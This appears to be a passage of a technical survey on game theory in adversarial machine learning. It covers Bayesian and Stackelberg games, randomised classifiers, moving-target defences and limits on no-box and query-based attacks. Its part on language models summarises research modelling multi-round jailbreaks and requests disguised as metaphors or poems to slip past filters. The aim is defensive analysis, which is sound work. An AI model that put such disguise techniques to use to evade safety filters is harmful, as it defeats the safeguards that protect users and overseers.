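Uniqueness matters because a defender who prepares for one equilibrium may face an attacker who is playing another. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) had looked for similar conditions in games where each side knows the other's costs. But uniqueness also means that keeping the weights secret does not protect the defender against an attacker who knows the training data, the defender's costs and the prior. The defender in the regression game does not randomise, so such an attacker can calculate the weights exactly.

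The defender's ignorance of c only makes the defence less precise, but the attacker's ignorance of a single weight's sign can be enough to stop the attack. Suppose a model has one feature, whose weight is either +1 or −1, so that the feature counts either for or against a message. The input starts at 0, the attacker wants a prediction of 1, and c is 9. An attacker who knows the sign raises the prediction to 0.9. One who thinks both signs equally likely does best to leave the input alone, because any change is as likely to lower the prediction as to raise it. One who is 80% sure of the sign moves the input by 0.54 in the more likely direction, which raises the prediction by 0.32 on average.

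Guo and colleagues tested the original game on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails. The defender who used the Bayesian equilibrium made smaller errors than one who used ordinary regression or one who assumed the attacker was certain to be average. Both alternatives did fairly well when the prior was narrow and badly when it was wide. The simulated attackers drew their costs from the same prior the defender used, so the test does not show how well the equilibrium works when the prior is wrong.

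### Attackers with unknown aims, and a free choice of classifier

Regression games limit the defender to one family of models but can still be large. With 50 features, 500 messages and ten types of attacker, the equilibrium has 50 + 50 × 500 × 10 = 250,050 unknowns. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, let the defender use any classifier but still found an equilibrium that needs only one number for each type of attacker.

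Their game extends one by Dritsoula et al. (2017), in which the defender knows the attacker's payoffs. In the extended game, an attacker of type i gains g_i(v) if input v gets through and loses l_i(v) if the classifier catches it. The defender knows these amounts for each type but has only a prior over which type it faces. A classifier is any rule that labels every possible input as an attack or as legitimate. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible inputs and 2^1024 possible classifiers, a number with 309 digits.

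The first reduction uses the fact that attackers don't care which rule catches them. A defender who chooses among rules at random gives each input v some probability of detection π(v), and the average payoff to an attacker of type i who sends v is

g_i(v) − π(v) × (g_i(v) + l_i(v))

The 1,024 detection probabilities therefore contain everything that matters about the defender's strategy.

The second reduction starts from what the defender is prepared to let attackers gain. Suppose the defender wants to stop type i from expecting more than G_i. The lowest detection probability that achieves this for every type is the largest of the values

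(g_i(v) − G_i) ÷ (g_i(v) + l_i(v))

or zero if they are all negative. Any higher probability would only add false alarms. The defender's problem is now to choose one limit per type so as to maximise

− p_a Σ p_i G_i − (1 − p_a) Σ P_0(v) C(v) π(v)

Here p_a is the share of inputs that are attacks, p_i is the prior probability of type i, P_0 is the distribution of legitimate inputs and C(v) is the cost of a false alarm. The first term is the expected loss to attackers, and the second is the expected cost of false alarms. The expression is concave and piecewise linear, so standard methods can find its maximum. To turn the probabilities back into classifiers, the defender draws a threshold at random between 0 and 1 and flags every input whose detection probability is at least that high.

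The method works because the game is essentially zero-sum. The attacker cannot affect the defender's loss from false alarms, so adding that loss to the attacker's payoff makes the two payoffs opposites without changing the attacker's behaviour. In equilibrium, the defender therefore gets the best average payoff that any strategy can guarantee against this mixture of types. This shortcut does not work for Bayesian games in general. Even deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case.

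Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the result with 284,807 card payments that European customers made in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. A fraudster gains the amount of a payment that goes through and nothing from a blocked one, while blocking a valid payment costs the bank a fraction ℓ of its amount. Under the formula, the bank should flag a payment of amount A with probability 1 − G/A if A is above G, and never otherwise. Every payment above G then has the same expected value to the fraudster, G, so the fraudster has no reason to try a larger one.

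The best limit is the amount exceeded by a share p_a ÷ ((1 − p_a)ℓ) of valid payments. When ℓ is 0.006, this share is 29% and the bank flags a €700 payment about 90% of the time, which corresponds to a limit of about €70. When ℓ is 0.074, the share is 2.3% and the bank flags the same payment about 10% of the time, which corresponds to a limit of about €630. The cost of false alarms therefore greatly affects how much an attacker can gain, even though the attacker knows the same things in both cases.

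This illustration has only one type of fraudster. Suppose there were a second type who loses €100 when the bank blocks a payment, and the bank wanted to limit each type's expected gain to €60. For a €300 payment, the bank would need a detection probability of 240 ÷ 300 = 80% for the first type, but only 240 ÷ 400 = 60% for the second. The bank cannot tell them apart, so it has to use 80% for both.

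### A secret on the defender's side

Rios Insua and colleagues describe three basic games, one for each level of attacker knowledge. In the white-box game, the attacker sees the defender's choice before acting. In the black-box game, the two sides choose at the same time. Because this game leaves out queries, it fits a no-box attack better than most attacks that researchers call black-box. In the gray-box game, the defender knows a secret v and makes a choice d. The attacker sees d but not v, then responds. For example, the attacker may know the training data but not the algorithm the defender fitted to it.

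As in the two-filter example, the attacker picks the attack with the highest average payoff over the possible secrets. But the average is now weighted by the probabilities p_A(v | d), which depend on the visible choice d because it may be a clue to the secret v. Game theorists call this a signalling game.

Such a clue can greatly help an attacker who thinks both filters equally likely and so succeeds 55% of the time. Suppose that 80% of operators who use filter A host their system in the cloud, and 20% of those who use filter B do. Seeing whether a system is in the cloud then makes the attacker 80% sure which filter it uses and raises the success rate to 76%. The attacker recovers 21 of the 35 percentage points lost by not knowing the filter, even though no one has leaked anything about the filter itself. If operators chose their hosting without regard to the filter, the rate would stay at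 55%. Keeping a component secret therefore also requires making sure that visible choices don't depend on it.

### Doing without a common prior

All these solutions assume common knowledge: each side knows the prior and the possible payoffs, knows that the other side knows them, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds in security. They add that if a defender fills gaps in this knowledge with single best guesses, small changes in those guesses may change the solution a lot.

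Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, is a way to advise only one side, without computing an equilibrium. The defender assigns probability distributions to the attacker's payoffs and beliefs, draws one set of values from them and calculates which attack would be best for the attacker. The defender repeats this many times and estimates the probability of each attack as the share of draws in which it was best. The defender then chooses the defence with the highest expected payoff under this forecast.

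The attacker's beliefs about the defender are the hardest part to estimate, because the defender has to imagine how the attacker analyses the defender's own problem. This brings back the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs that Harsanyi's lottery avoided. Rios Insua and colleagues stop the chain at the level where the defender has no more information to use. There they use a non-informative distribution, which, as far as practicable, favours no possibility over another. In the gray-box game, the defender has to forecast what the attacker will infer about the secret from the visible choice.

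The two-filter example shows the benefit and the risk of relying on a forecast of the attacker's choice. Suppose the defender believes that the probability the attacker assigns to filter A lies between 30% and 90%, with every value equally likely. The attacker uses attack a whenever that probability is above 50%, so the defender forecasts attack a with probability two thirds. The best defence is then to run filter B, which holds the forecast success rate to 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 43%. Tossing a coin between the filters would give 55% whatever the attacker believes. But if the attacker in fact expects filter B, the attack succeeds against it 90% of the time. Running filter B is better than the coin toss only if the attacker chooses attack a more than half the time.

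This guarantee is the best reply to the objection, at least for zero-sum games. A defender who follows Roussillon and Loiseau's equilibrium doesn't need to know what attackers believe, since no attack can push the average payoff below the guaranteed level. The defender also doesn't need to know the prior in advance, because the training method estimates the best limits from a labelled sample of past inputs. The probability that it finds exactly the right limits approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows. The method does need each attacker type's payoffs for the inputs in the sample, so it answers the objection about priors better than the one about payoffs.

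Game theorists have also weakened the assumption, and Guo and colleagues mention two examples. Mertens and Zamir (1985) constructed a space of types large enough to include players' beliefs about each other's beliefs, and Aghassi and Bertsimas (2006) analysed games in which players know only the range of possible payoffs, not their probabilities. Adversarial risk analysis also requires assumptions about beliefs, because the defender has to supply the distributions at every level.

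Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, tested the approach on Spambase. Their filter considers every original message that a spammer could have turned into the one received, and weights each by the forecast probability of that change. The simulated spammer could add at most one word, and knew how likely the filter was to flag each altered message. The comparison was with naive Bayes, a standard spam filter that ignores attackers, and the results are averages over 100 random splits of the data:

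| | Accuracy | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 88.6% | 19.0% |
| Naive Bayes, under attack | 76.1% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial risk analysis, under attack | 91.9% | 17.7% |

The new filter did better under attack than naive Bayes did when not under attack, mainly because it wrongly flagged fewer genuine messages as spam (1.9% of them). The paper gives the rate for naive Bayes as 68%, but its accuracy figures imply about 6.5%. Naveiro and colleagues attribute the improvement to the designer's knowledge of spammers. Adding a word takes so little effort that almost every spammer will do it, so a message that looks like unaltered spam is probably genuine.

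That reasoning depends on how accurately the defender models the spammer, and in this test the spammer's payoffs equaled the averages the defender had assumed. Accuracy fell as the defender became less certain of the spammer's beliefs. The method is also slow. If a message could have come from 21 originals, the basic version simulates 21,000 decisions by the spammer to classify it.

A further experiment varied the spammer's beliefs about the filter and compared adversarial risk analysis with a game-theoretic solution that treated those beliefs as known. When the spammer behaved almost as expected, the two performed about equally well, though a defender who allowed for too much uncertainty did worse than the game-theoretic solution. As the spammer's beliefs moved further from the assumed values, adversarial risk analysis did better, and its accuracy stayed above 87%. But the game-theoretic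 solution came from a game with complete information, not a Bayesian game, so the result does not show that dropping the common prior helps. The experiment also spread the spammer's beliefs around the defender's guess, so it did not test a guess that is consistently wrong in one direction, as when the defender in the two-filter example runs B against an attacker who expects B.

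## Theory: public rules, secret draws and randomised defences

A defender who runs filter B because the attacker probably expects filter A relies on the attacker not to think one step further. Cryptographers have long had a rule against depending on such secrets. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key is the easiest part to hide and replace, because it is short and random and its owner can change it quickly. Many people have to know how the cipher itself works, and replacing it takes years.

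In a game, the result of a random draw serves as the key. The defender chooses a mixed strategy, makes the probabilities public, and hides only which option was drawn. In the two-filter example, this limits the attacker to 55%, compared with 90% for an attacker who sees the draw. The defender can make a fresh draw for every input, or draw once and keep the result, as with the secret key in Gmail's malware scanner. A result kept in use for a long time can leak through the target's answers.

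### Committing to a mixed strategy

Announcing a strategy can even help the side that announces it. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates this with a Stackelberg game between a leader, who commits, and a follower, who responds. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

| | Follower chooses L | Follower chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
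| Leader chooses D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader chooses U, which gives the leader one more than D whatever the follower does. The follower therefore chooses L, and the leader receives 1. A leader who commits to D receives 2, because the follower then prefers R. A leader who commits to choosing D with probability 51% and U with probability 49% does better still. The follower expects 0.51 from R and 0.49 from L, so chooses R, and the leader receives 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49 on average.

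This works only if the commitment is binding. A leader who merely announced D would want to switch back to U, and the follower would expect that. The draw must also stay hidden. Conitzer distinguishes committing to a mixed strategy from tossing a coin and committing to the result. In the second case, the follower sees the result before acting, and the leader can never get more than 2.

As the leader's mixture approaches even odds, its payoff approaches 2.5. At exactly even odds, the follower has no reason to prefer R to L, and if it picks L, the leader receives only 0.5. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that, for almost all payoffs, the leader's best commitment either involves no randomness or leaves the follower an equally good reply that hurts the leader. In this example, the leader can avoid that danger by using the 49/51 mixture, which lowers its payoff by only 0.01.

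Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because two replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. They also have a stronger property, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. If S is the attack success rate, then

min over defender's mixtures of (max over attacks of S) = max over attacker's mixtures of (min over defences of S)

The left side of the equation gives the outcome when the attacker knows the defender's mixture and replies to it, and the right side gives the outcome when the defender knows the attacker's mixture and replies to that. Because the two outcomes are equal, a defender who uses the best mixture loses nothing by publishing it. This proves Kerckhoffs's principle for contests over a success rate. The proof doesn't cover a defender with a poorly chosen mixture, who may well gain by keeping it secret.

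### Several types of attacker

With one type of attacker, the best commitment is easy to compute. For each possible attack, the defender finds the best mixture among those that would make the attacker choose that attack, then keeps the mixture that gives the best result overall. Each search is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that this approach is efficient for two-player games, but that the problem becomes NP-hard when the defender faces several types of attacker, as in a Bayesian Stackelberg game.

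The difficulty comes from the number of attacker strategies. Harsanyi's construction merges all the types into one attacker whose strategy names an attack for each type. With 4 attacks and 14 types, there are 4^14, or about 268 million, strategies, and the older method needs a linear program for each. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) notes that if the defender also has private information, a commitment without randomness must name an action for each of the defender's types, so the number of possible commitments grows exponentially too.

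Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, introduced a faster algorithm called DOBSS, which keeps the types separate. Let x_i be the probability that the defender uses set-up i, and let q_lj be 1 if attacker type l chooses attack j and 0 otherwise. Type l occurs with probability p_l, and R_lij and C_lij are the payoffs to the defender and the attacker. The defender maximises

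Σ p_l R_lij x_i q_lj

where the sum runs over all types, set-ups and attacks. Each type chooses exactly one attack, and for every type l and attack j,

0 ≤ a_l − Σ_i C_lij x_i ≤ (1 − q_lj) M

Here a_l is the highest payoff type l can get, and M is a large number. The left-hand inequality ensures no attack pays type l more than a_l. For the attack type l chooses, the right-hand side is zero, so that attack must pay exactly a_l. For every other attack, the right-hand side is too large to have any effect. A change of variables then makes the objective linear by removing the product of x_i and q_lj. With 4 attacks and 14 types, the program has only 56 yes-or-no variables. In the worst case a solver has to try every combination, but it can usually rule out large groups at once.

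Paruchuri and colleagues tested the algorithm, DOBSS, on a simulated robot that guards houses against robbers. The robbers know how often the robot takes each route, but not which route it will take that day. With two houses and 14 types of robber, two older methods took about 1,000 seconds, while DOBSS took less than 0.1 seconds. With four houses, the older methods could handle at most five types within half an hour, while DOBSS handled 14 in under 400 seconds. *Quality-bounded Solutions for Finite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Jain, Kiekintveld and Tambe, 2011) reports that the fastest such algorithm had been in use at Los Angeles airport for more than three years. *Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Strategies for Robust Adversarial Classifiers* (Quadri, 2025) uses the same kind of game to train image classifiers against several attackers at once.

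### A coin toss between two classifiers

A classifier's adversarial risk is the share of inputs it gets wrong when an attacker can alter each input within a set limit. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which choosing randomly between two classifiers has a lower adversarial risk than using either alone.

In this example, every input is a point on a line. Half of the inputs are at 0 and are labelled "negative". A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at +1, and these are labelled "positive". The attacker can move each point by at most 1. Classifier f₁ outputs "positive" only for points to the left of −½, and classifier f₂ only for points to the right of +½.

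Without an attack, f₁ misclassifies only the points at +1, so its error rate is ¼. An attacker who knows that the target runs f₁ moves the points at 0 to −1, where f₁ classifies them as positive, and the points at −1 to 0, where f₁ classifies them as negative. The points at +1 were already misclassified, so the adversarial risk is 1. By symmetry, f₂ also has an adversarial risk of 1.

Now suppose the defender tosses a fair coin for each input to choose the classifier. The attacker can still move the positive points, which are half of the inputs, to 0, where both classifiers are wrong. A negative point at 0 fools only f₁ if moved to −1 and only f₂ if moved to +1, so the attack works half the time. The adversarial risk is ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾. An attacker who could see the coin would bring the risk back to 1, so hiding the draw lowers it by 25 percentage points.

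The attacker also needs to randomise. If the attacker always moved the points at 0 to +1, the defender could switch to f₁ and lower the risk to ½. An attacker who chooses the direction by a coin toss achieves a risk of ¾ whatever the defender does with the two classifiers. However, the example doesn't show that the mixture is the best possible defence, because a classifier that always answered "negative" would be wrong only half the time, with or without an attack.

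Meunier and colleagues prove that the equality in von Neumann's theorem holds for their general game, in which the defender can mix any classifiers from a given set and the attacker can randomise how they alter inputs. The main requirement is that the loss from an error has an upper limit. The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the defender may only be able to get arbitrarily close to one. Randomising never raises the lowest achievable adversarial risk and sometimes lowers it, but for ordinary errors the best single classifier is as good as the best mixture.

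### Whether a fixed classifier can be best

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) asked whether any deterministic classifier could be the best defence against every attack. In their game, the attacker is penalised for altering inputs, which represents limited resources or the risk of detection. In the simpler version, the attacker's score is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong minus λ times the share the attacker altered, where λ is between 0 and 1.

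They prove that this game has no pure equilibrium, meaning no classifier and attack that are each the best reply to the other. The best attack moves inputs near the classifier's boundary to the other side and leaves the rest alone. The strip on the positive side of the boundary then contains only negative inputs, and the strip on the negative side only positive ones. The defender's best reply is to swap the labels in the two strips. But the new classifier would have been wrong about the moved inputs even where they started, so the attacker incurs a penalty for needless moves and would do better with a different attack. The argument depends on this penalty. Without it, the attacker would have no reason to avoid needless moves, and an equilibrium could exist.

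Pinot and colleagues conclude that an attack meant to work against any classifier is always weaker than one designed for a known classifier. Their theorem does not quantify the difference.

Their other main result is that for any deterministic classifier h₁, some random mixture beats it. The mixture uses h₁ with probability α and otherwise uses h₂, the best reply to the best attack on h₁. If α is less than 1 but greater than both λ and 1 − λ, the attacker's best score against the mixture is lower than against h₁ alone. The attacker knows α but not which classifier will handle a given input.

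The condition on α ties the defender's possible improvement to λ, the attacker's penalty for altering an input. An alteration that fools only h₂ works with probability 1 − α, which is less than λ, so it isn't worth making. The defender can therefore add h₂ without worrying about its separate weaknesses. But the original attack on h₁ still works with probability α, so the mixture can lower the attacker's score by at most 1 − α. This improvement is always smaller than λ, so it is negligible when the penalty is close to zero.

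Pinot and colleagues also tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. One network had adversarial training, which means that it learned from altered images as well as ordinary ones. The attacks took account of the mixture's exact probabilities:

| | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained network | 83% | 42% |
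| Random mixture of two networks | 80% | 55% |

### When mixing fails

Later work found that mixtures are often less useful than these results suggest. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives conditions for a random mixture to help and limits on how much it can help. For two classifiers, the main considerations fit in a table, which shows how often the attacker succeeds on inputs of four kinds:

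| Alterations available for the input | Classifier 1 alone | Classifier 2 alone | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that fools both | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One for each, but none that fools both | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| One that fools classifier 1 only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| One that fools classifier 2 only | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Mixing doesn't reduce the risk for inputs in the first row. An even mixture beats the better classifier only if the share of inputs in the second row is larger than the difference between the shares in the third and fourth. Suppose the four shares are 30%, 5%, 5% and 25%. Classifier 1 alone then has an adversarial risk of 40%, classifier 2 has 60%, and the even mixture has 47.5%, so the defender should use classifier 1 alone. Uneven odds don't help, because with two classifiers the best choice is always either the even mixture or the better classifier alone.

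A mixture of classifiers is never worse than its worst member, since the attacker has to choose one alteration to use against all the members. But the attacker can always target a single member, so a mixture of n equally likely classifiers can't reduce the risk below 1/n of its worst member's risk.

Tests can also make a mixture look safer than it is. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) calls an attack method inconsistent if it can miss a harmful alteration of an input that all the members classify correctly. In Meunier and colleagues' example, moving a point left raises its score from f₁ by exactly as much as it lowers its score from f₂, so the average score is the same everywhere on the line. An attack that tried to change the average score would leave every point where it was and measure an error rate of ¼, when the true adversarial risk is ¾. The 55% accuracy that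 Pinot and colleagues measured under attack is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack could lower.

*Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) proves that it is NP-hard to determine whether a set of classifiers can withstand every randomised attack, even though the best such attack needs to mix only a limited number of fixed attacks.

Operators may also object to a system that gives different answers to the same input. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) converts a randomised classifier into a deterministic one by drawing many classifiers in advance and taking a majority vote. With three classifiers, an alteration that fools one of them succeeds a third of the time against a random choice and never against a vote, while an alteration that fools two succeeds two thirds of the time against a random choice and every time against a vote. An attacker who learns which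 classifiers were drawn faces a deterministic classifier that they know completely.

### Switching between models

In computer security, a moving-target defence keeps changing a system's configuration so that what attackers have learned goes out of date. The survey *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (2019) lists Bayesian Stackelberg games among the common ways to design one. *MTDeep* (2017) applies the idea to image classifiers. The defender switches at random between several neural networks without knowing whether a given user is an attacker, and finds the best probability of choosing each network by solving the optimisation problem used in DOBSS.

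The game needs a table showing how each network performs against each attack. Part of it is below, with the network in use on the left and its accuracy under attacks made for four different networks:

| | Attack on VGG-F | Attack on GoogLeNet | Attack on VGG-16 | Attack on VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 6.3% | 51.6% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 53.8% | 21.1% | 60.8% | 60.2% |
| VGG-16 | 36.6% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 26.9% |
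| VGG-19 | 36.0% | 46.4% | 26.5% | 22.2% |

VGG-F and GoogLeNet are vulnerable to different attacks. A defender who uses VGG-F 42% of the time and GoogLeNet 58% of the time keeps an accuracy of at least 34% against all four attacks, while GoogLeNet alone can fall to 21%. Adding models helps little if they share the same weaknesses. VGG-16 and VGG-19 have similar designs, and an attack on one works nearly as well on the other, so the best mixture of the two guarantees only 24%, compared with 22% for VGG-19 alone.

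These figures cover only attacks made for a single network. An attacker who knew the list of networks could instead look for one alteration that works on all of them. The table omits such attacks, so it could overstate the benefit of switching.

Moving-target defences are also hard to optimise when the contest repeats. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a general security game in which a defender protects one of K sites in each round and an attacker strikes one. Each side's choice can depend on what both did in the previous round. With ten sites, the defender's strategy consists of 1,000 probabilities, and finding the best strategy to commit to means solving an optimisation problem that needs 1,000 yes-or-no variables to represent the attacker's reply.

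One proposed method needs less computation. It uses zero-determinant strategies, which let the defender force the two players' long-run average payoffs, u_D for the defender and u_A for the attacker, to satisfy αu_D + βu_A + γ = 0 whatever the attacker does. Such strategies exist only under certain conditions, and at best they do as well for the defender as the optimal commitment.

### Randomising when false alarms are costly

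*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) studies the original version of Roussillon and Loiseau's game, which has only one type of attacker. An attacker who behaves in way v gains R(v), and loses c_d if the classifier flags it. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's, minus a penalty for false alarms, so this game too has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game.

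In equilibrium, the defender usually has to randomise. It can do so by choosing at random among simple rules, each of which flags every behaviour whose reward to the attacker is above some threshold. With n possible behaviours, there are at most n + 1 such rules.

An invented example shows how the equilibrium works. Users send 1, 2, 3 or 4 requests at a time. An attacker gains a reward equal to the number sent, but loses 4 if caught. Legitimate users send these numbers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The defender would lose 8, on the same scale, if it always flagged legitimate users.

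| Requests | Legitimate users | Attacker | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 50% |

The attacker expects 2 from sending two requests, 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 from sending three, and 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2 from sending four, so it has no reason to prefer any of them. The defender is also indifferent about flagging four requests, because it gains 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 by catching 20% of attacks and loses 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 through false alarms. The same holds for three requests. So among the request counts that the defender flags only some of the time, the attacker chooses each in proportion to how often legitimate users send it. Dritsoula and colleagues describe this as mimicking normal behaviour, but only among the most rewarding options.

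To produce these odds, the defender flags three or more requests a quarter of the time, flags only four requests another quarter of the time, and flags nothing the remaining half. An attacker who could see the current threshold would send two, three or four requests accordingly and expect 3.25 instead of 2. The attacker gains nothing from being told only the odds, because in equilibrium they already act on them.

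Dritsoula and colleagues assume that attackers keep their reward even if the defender catches them. They note that this fits fake news and malicious apps, which do harm before anyone removes them, but not spam that a filter blocks before delivery.

Whether any defence is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) calculates overall accuracy as (1 − ρ) × accuracy without attack + ρ × accuracy under attack, where ρ is the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. Using published results for adversarial training, it finds that an undefended network is more accurate overall than an adversarially trained one if ρ is below about 17%. When the same formula is applied to the CIFAR-10 results of Pinot and colleagues, the ordinary network is most accurate when ρ is below 11%, the adversarially trained network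 between 11% and 19%, and the random mixture above 19%. The formula gives all errors equal weight. If a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake, defence is worthwhile at lower values of ρ.

### Games for language models

Two recent models apply these ideas to attacks on language models. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) treats a conversation as a game with several rounds. In each round the defender accepts, rejects or redirects the latest prompt, and the attacker sees the response before writing the next one. If the conversation ends in a jailbreak, the attacker receives 1 and the defender −1. Otherwise both receive 0.

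In principle, the defender can solve such a game backwards, working out the best outcome from each possible last round, then using those results to choose in the round before, and so on. This method accounts for responses that look safe but give the attacker an opening later. There are far too many possible conversations to check, so Han and Zhu instead define a local equilibrium, which requires that the current prompt has failed and that the average success rate of similar prompts is no more than a small number ε. A single blocked prompt therefore does not show that the system is safe, because slightly different prompts might still succeed.

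Both players see the whole conversation, and neither has a type, so the model leaves out the attacker's initial ignorance of the target. The payoffs also don't penalise refusing legitimate requests. A defender who rejected everything would never lose, so the game as defined can't determine how strict a useful system should be.

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who disguises a forbidden request, for instance as a metaphor or a poem, and a defender who filters both prompts and responses. The attacker has aim i with probability p_i and chooses among n disguises. The defender divides a limited budget c among the pairs of aim and disguise, and each pair's share determines how likely the filters are to catch it. The attacker knows these probabilities and picks the disguise that the filters are least likely to catch.

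If effort spent on one disguise gives no protection against others, the attacker's success rate in equilibrium is

1 − (c ÷ n) × (largest p_i)

The defender spends the whole budget on the most common aim and divides it equally among the disguises. The number of disguises, n, grows quickly when the attacker combines techniques. An attacker with 20 techniques can form 20 disguises that use one technique each, or 1,140 that use three. With four equally likely aims and a budget of 4, the attacker's success rate is 95% with 20 disguises and 99.9% with 1,140. Wu and colleagues note that elaborate disguises may make the model's response less useful to the attacker, an effect this version of the game ignores.

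Knowing how the defender divided the budget gives the attacker no advantage here, because every disguise is equally likely to work. But if the defender can make the attacker falsely believe that a particular disguise is the weak point, the defender can concentrate the budget on that disguise. In the example, the defender could then cover all four aims and reduce the attacker's success rate to zero.

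The high success rates depend heavily on the assumption that protection against one disguise doesn't carry over to others. If it carried over fully, then by the same formula for the general game the defender would get the full benefit of the budget without any deception, and the success rate in the example would again be zero. Real filters presumably fall somewhere in between, so estimating an attacker's chances requires measuring how well a filter trained on some disguises catches others.

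## Theory: attackers with no access and attackers who learn from queries

The attackers in most of these games know which defences the target might use and how well each attack works against them. Real attackers may know only roughly what kind of model they face. They can prepare a single attack meant to work on every model of that kind, or they can send queries and learn from the answers. There are theoretical limits on what either approach can achieve, and on how long a defender's secret lasts against an attacker who keeps trying.

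### One attack for a whole class of models

*Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) studies a no-box attacker, who cannot query the target. The attacker knows a class F of models that includes the target, such as all networks with a certain architecture, and has data similar to the target's training data. The larger F is, the less the attacker knows about the target. If F contains only the target, the attacker has white-box knowledge.

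The attacker trains a generator g, a program that alters inputs, against an imaginary defender who always picks the model in F that copes best with the altered inputs. The attacker's problem is

max over g of ( min over f in F of E[ ℓ( f(g(x, y, z)), y ) ] )

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and z is a random number that lets the generator vary its alterations. The loss ℓ is large when the model's prediction is far from y, and the generator can move each input by at most a set distance.

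The solution guarantees the attacker a certain average loss against every model in F, even the hardest to fool, without requiring a prior over the class. In the two-filter example, choosing between the attacks by a coin toss guarantees an expected success rate of 55%. For an attacker who is 80% sure of filter A, this is 21 percentage points lower than the rate expected from acting on that belief, but if the filter turns out to be B, the coin toss gives 55% instead of 20%.

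Bose and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the order of the two steps makes no difference:

max over g of (min over f of the loss) = min over f of (max over g of the loss)

The right side is the loss that a white-box attacker can inflict on the most robust model in the class, and an attacker who knows only the class can guarantee the same loss. If the target is that most robust model, the attacker would gain nothing from knowing it. Against a weaker model, a white-box attacker may do much better, but the theorem does not quantify the difference.

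The proof requires the loss and the distance to be convex, the generator to be able to represent any permitted way of altering inputs, and F to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The two filters show why F must be convex. If F contains only A and B, an attacker who doesn't know which filter is in use can guarantee 55%, while one who does know gets 90% against either, so the two sides of the equation differ. If F also includes choosing between the filters by coin toss, the coin toss is its most robust member. An attacker who knows the odds but not the result can then get at most 55%, and the two sides are equal.

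Linear models with fixed features form a convex class, as does the set of all possible classifiers, but neural networks with a fixed architecture do not. Bose and colleagues argue that these networks come close to forming one, but leave open whether training will find the equilibrium.

The guaranteed loss cannot rise as the class grows, because the imaginary defender has more models to choose from. Bose and colleagues illustrate this with points that form two interlocking crescents. Against models that separate the crescents with a straight line, the best attack shifts each crescent as a block. Against models with more flexible boundaries, the best attack pushes the corners of the crescents together, and the guaranteed loss is lower. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's rule that a short list of possible architectures dominates a longer one containing it follows the same logic, but here the difference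 can be measured as a change in guaranteed loss.

The guarantee holds only if the target is in the class. Suppose the target runs a third filter, C, against which each attack succeeds only 5% of the time. The attacker, who expected a success rate of at least 55%, gets 5%. Including C in the class from the start would not have helped, because the same two attacks would then have guaranteed only 5%.

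Real models often resemble one another more than that. In tests by Bose and colleagues on small images, attacks prepared on one architecture caused error rates of 80% to 97% on ordinary networks with other architectures. The error rate was only 22% on an adversarially trained network, which already got 13% of unaltered images wrong.

### How many queries an attacker needs

An attacker who can send queries can find out which member of the class the target is. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, asked how many queries this takes. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm, the data distribution and the correct label of every input. It lacks only the defender's training sample and any random choices made during training. If training involves no randomness, an attacker who also had the sample would need no queries.

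They define query complexity as the smallest number of yes-or-no queries with which some attacker can, with 99% probability, achieve at least half the error rate of the best white-box attack. The attacker uses the answers to choose a rule for altering inputs. Let s be the largest share of possible trained models against which any single rule is good enough, and let κ be the probability of failure that the attacker accepts. Then

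number of queries ≥ log₂( (1 − κ) ÷ s )

The proof is a counting argument. The answers to q yes-or-no queries can form at most 2^q patterns, so the attacker chooses among at most 2^q rules. Each rule works against at most a share s of the possible models, so together the rules cover at most a share 2^q × s. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker needs 2^q × s to be at least 1 − κ.

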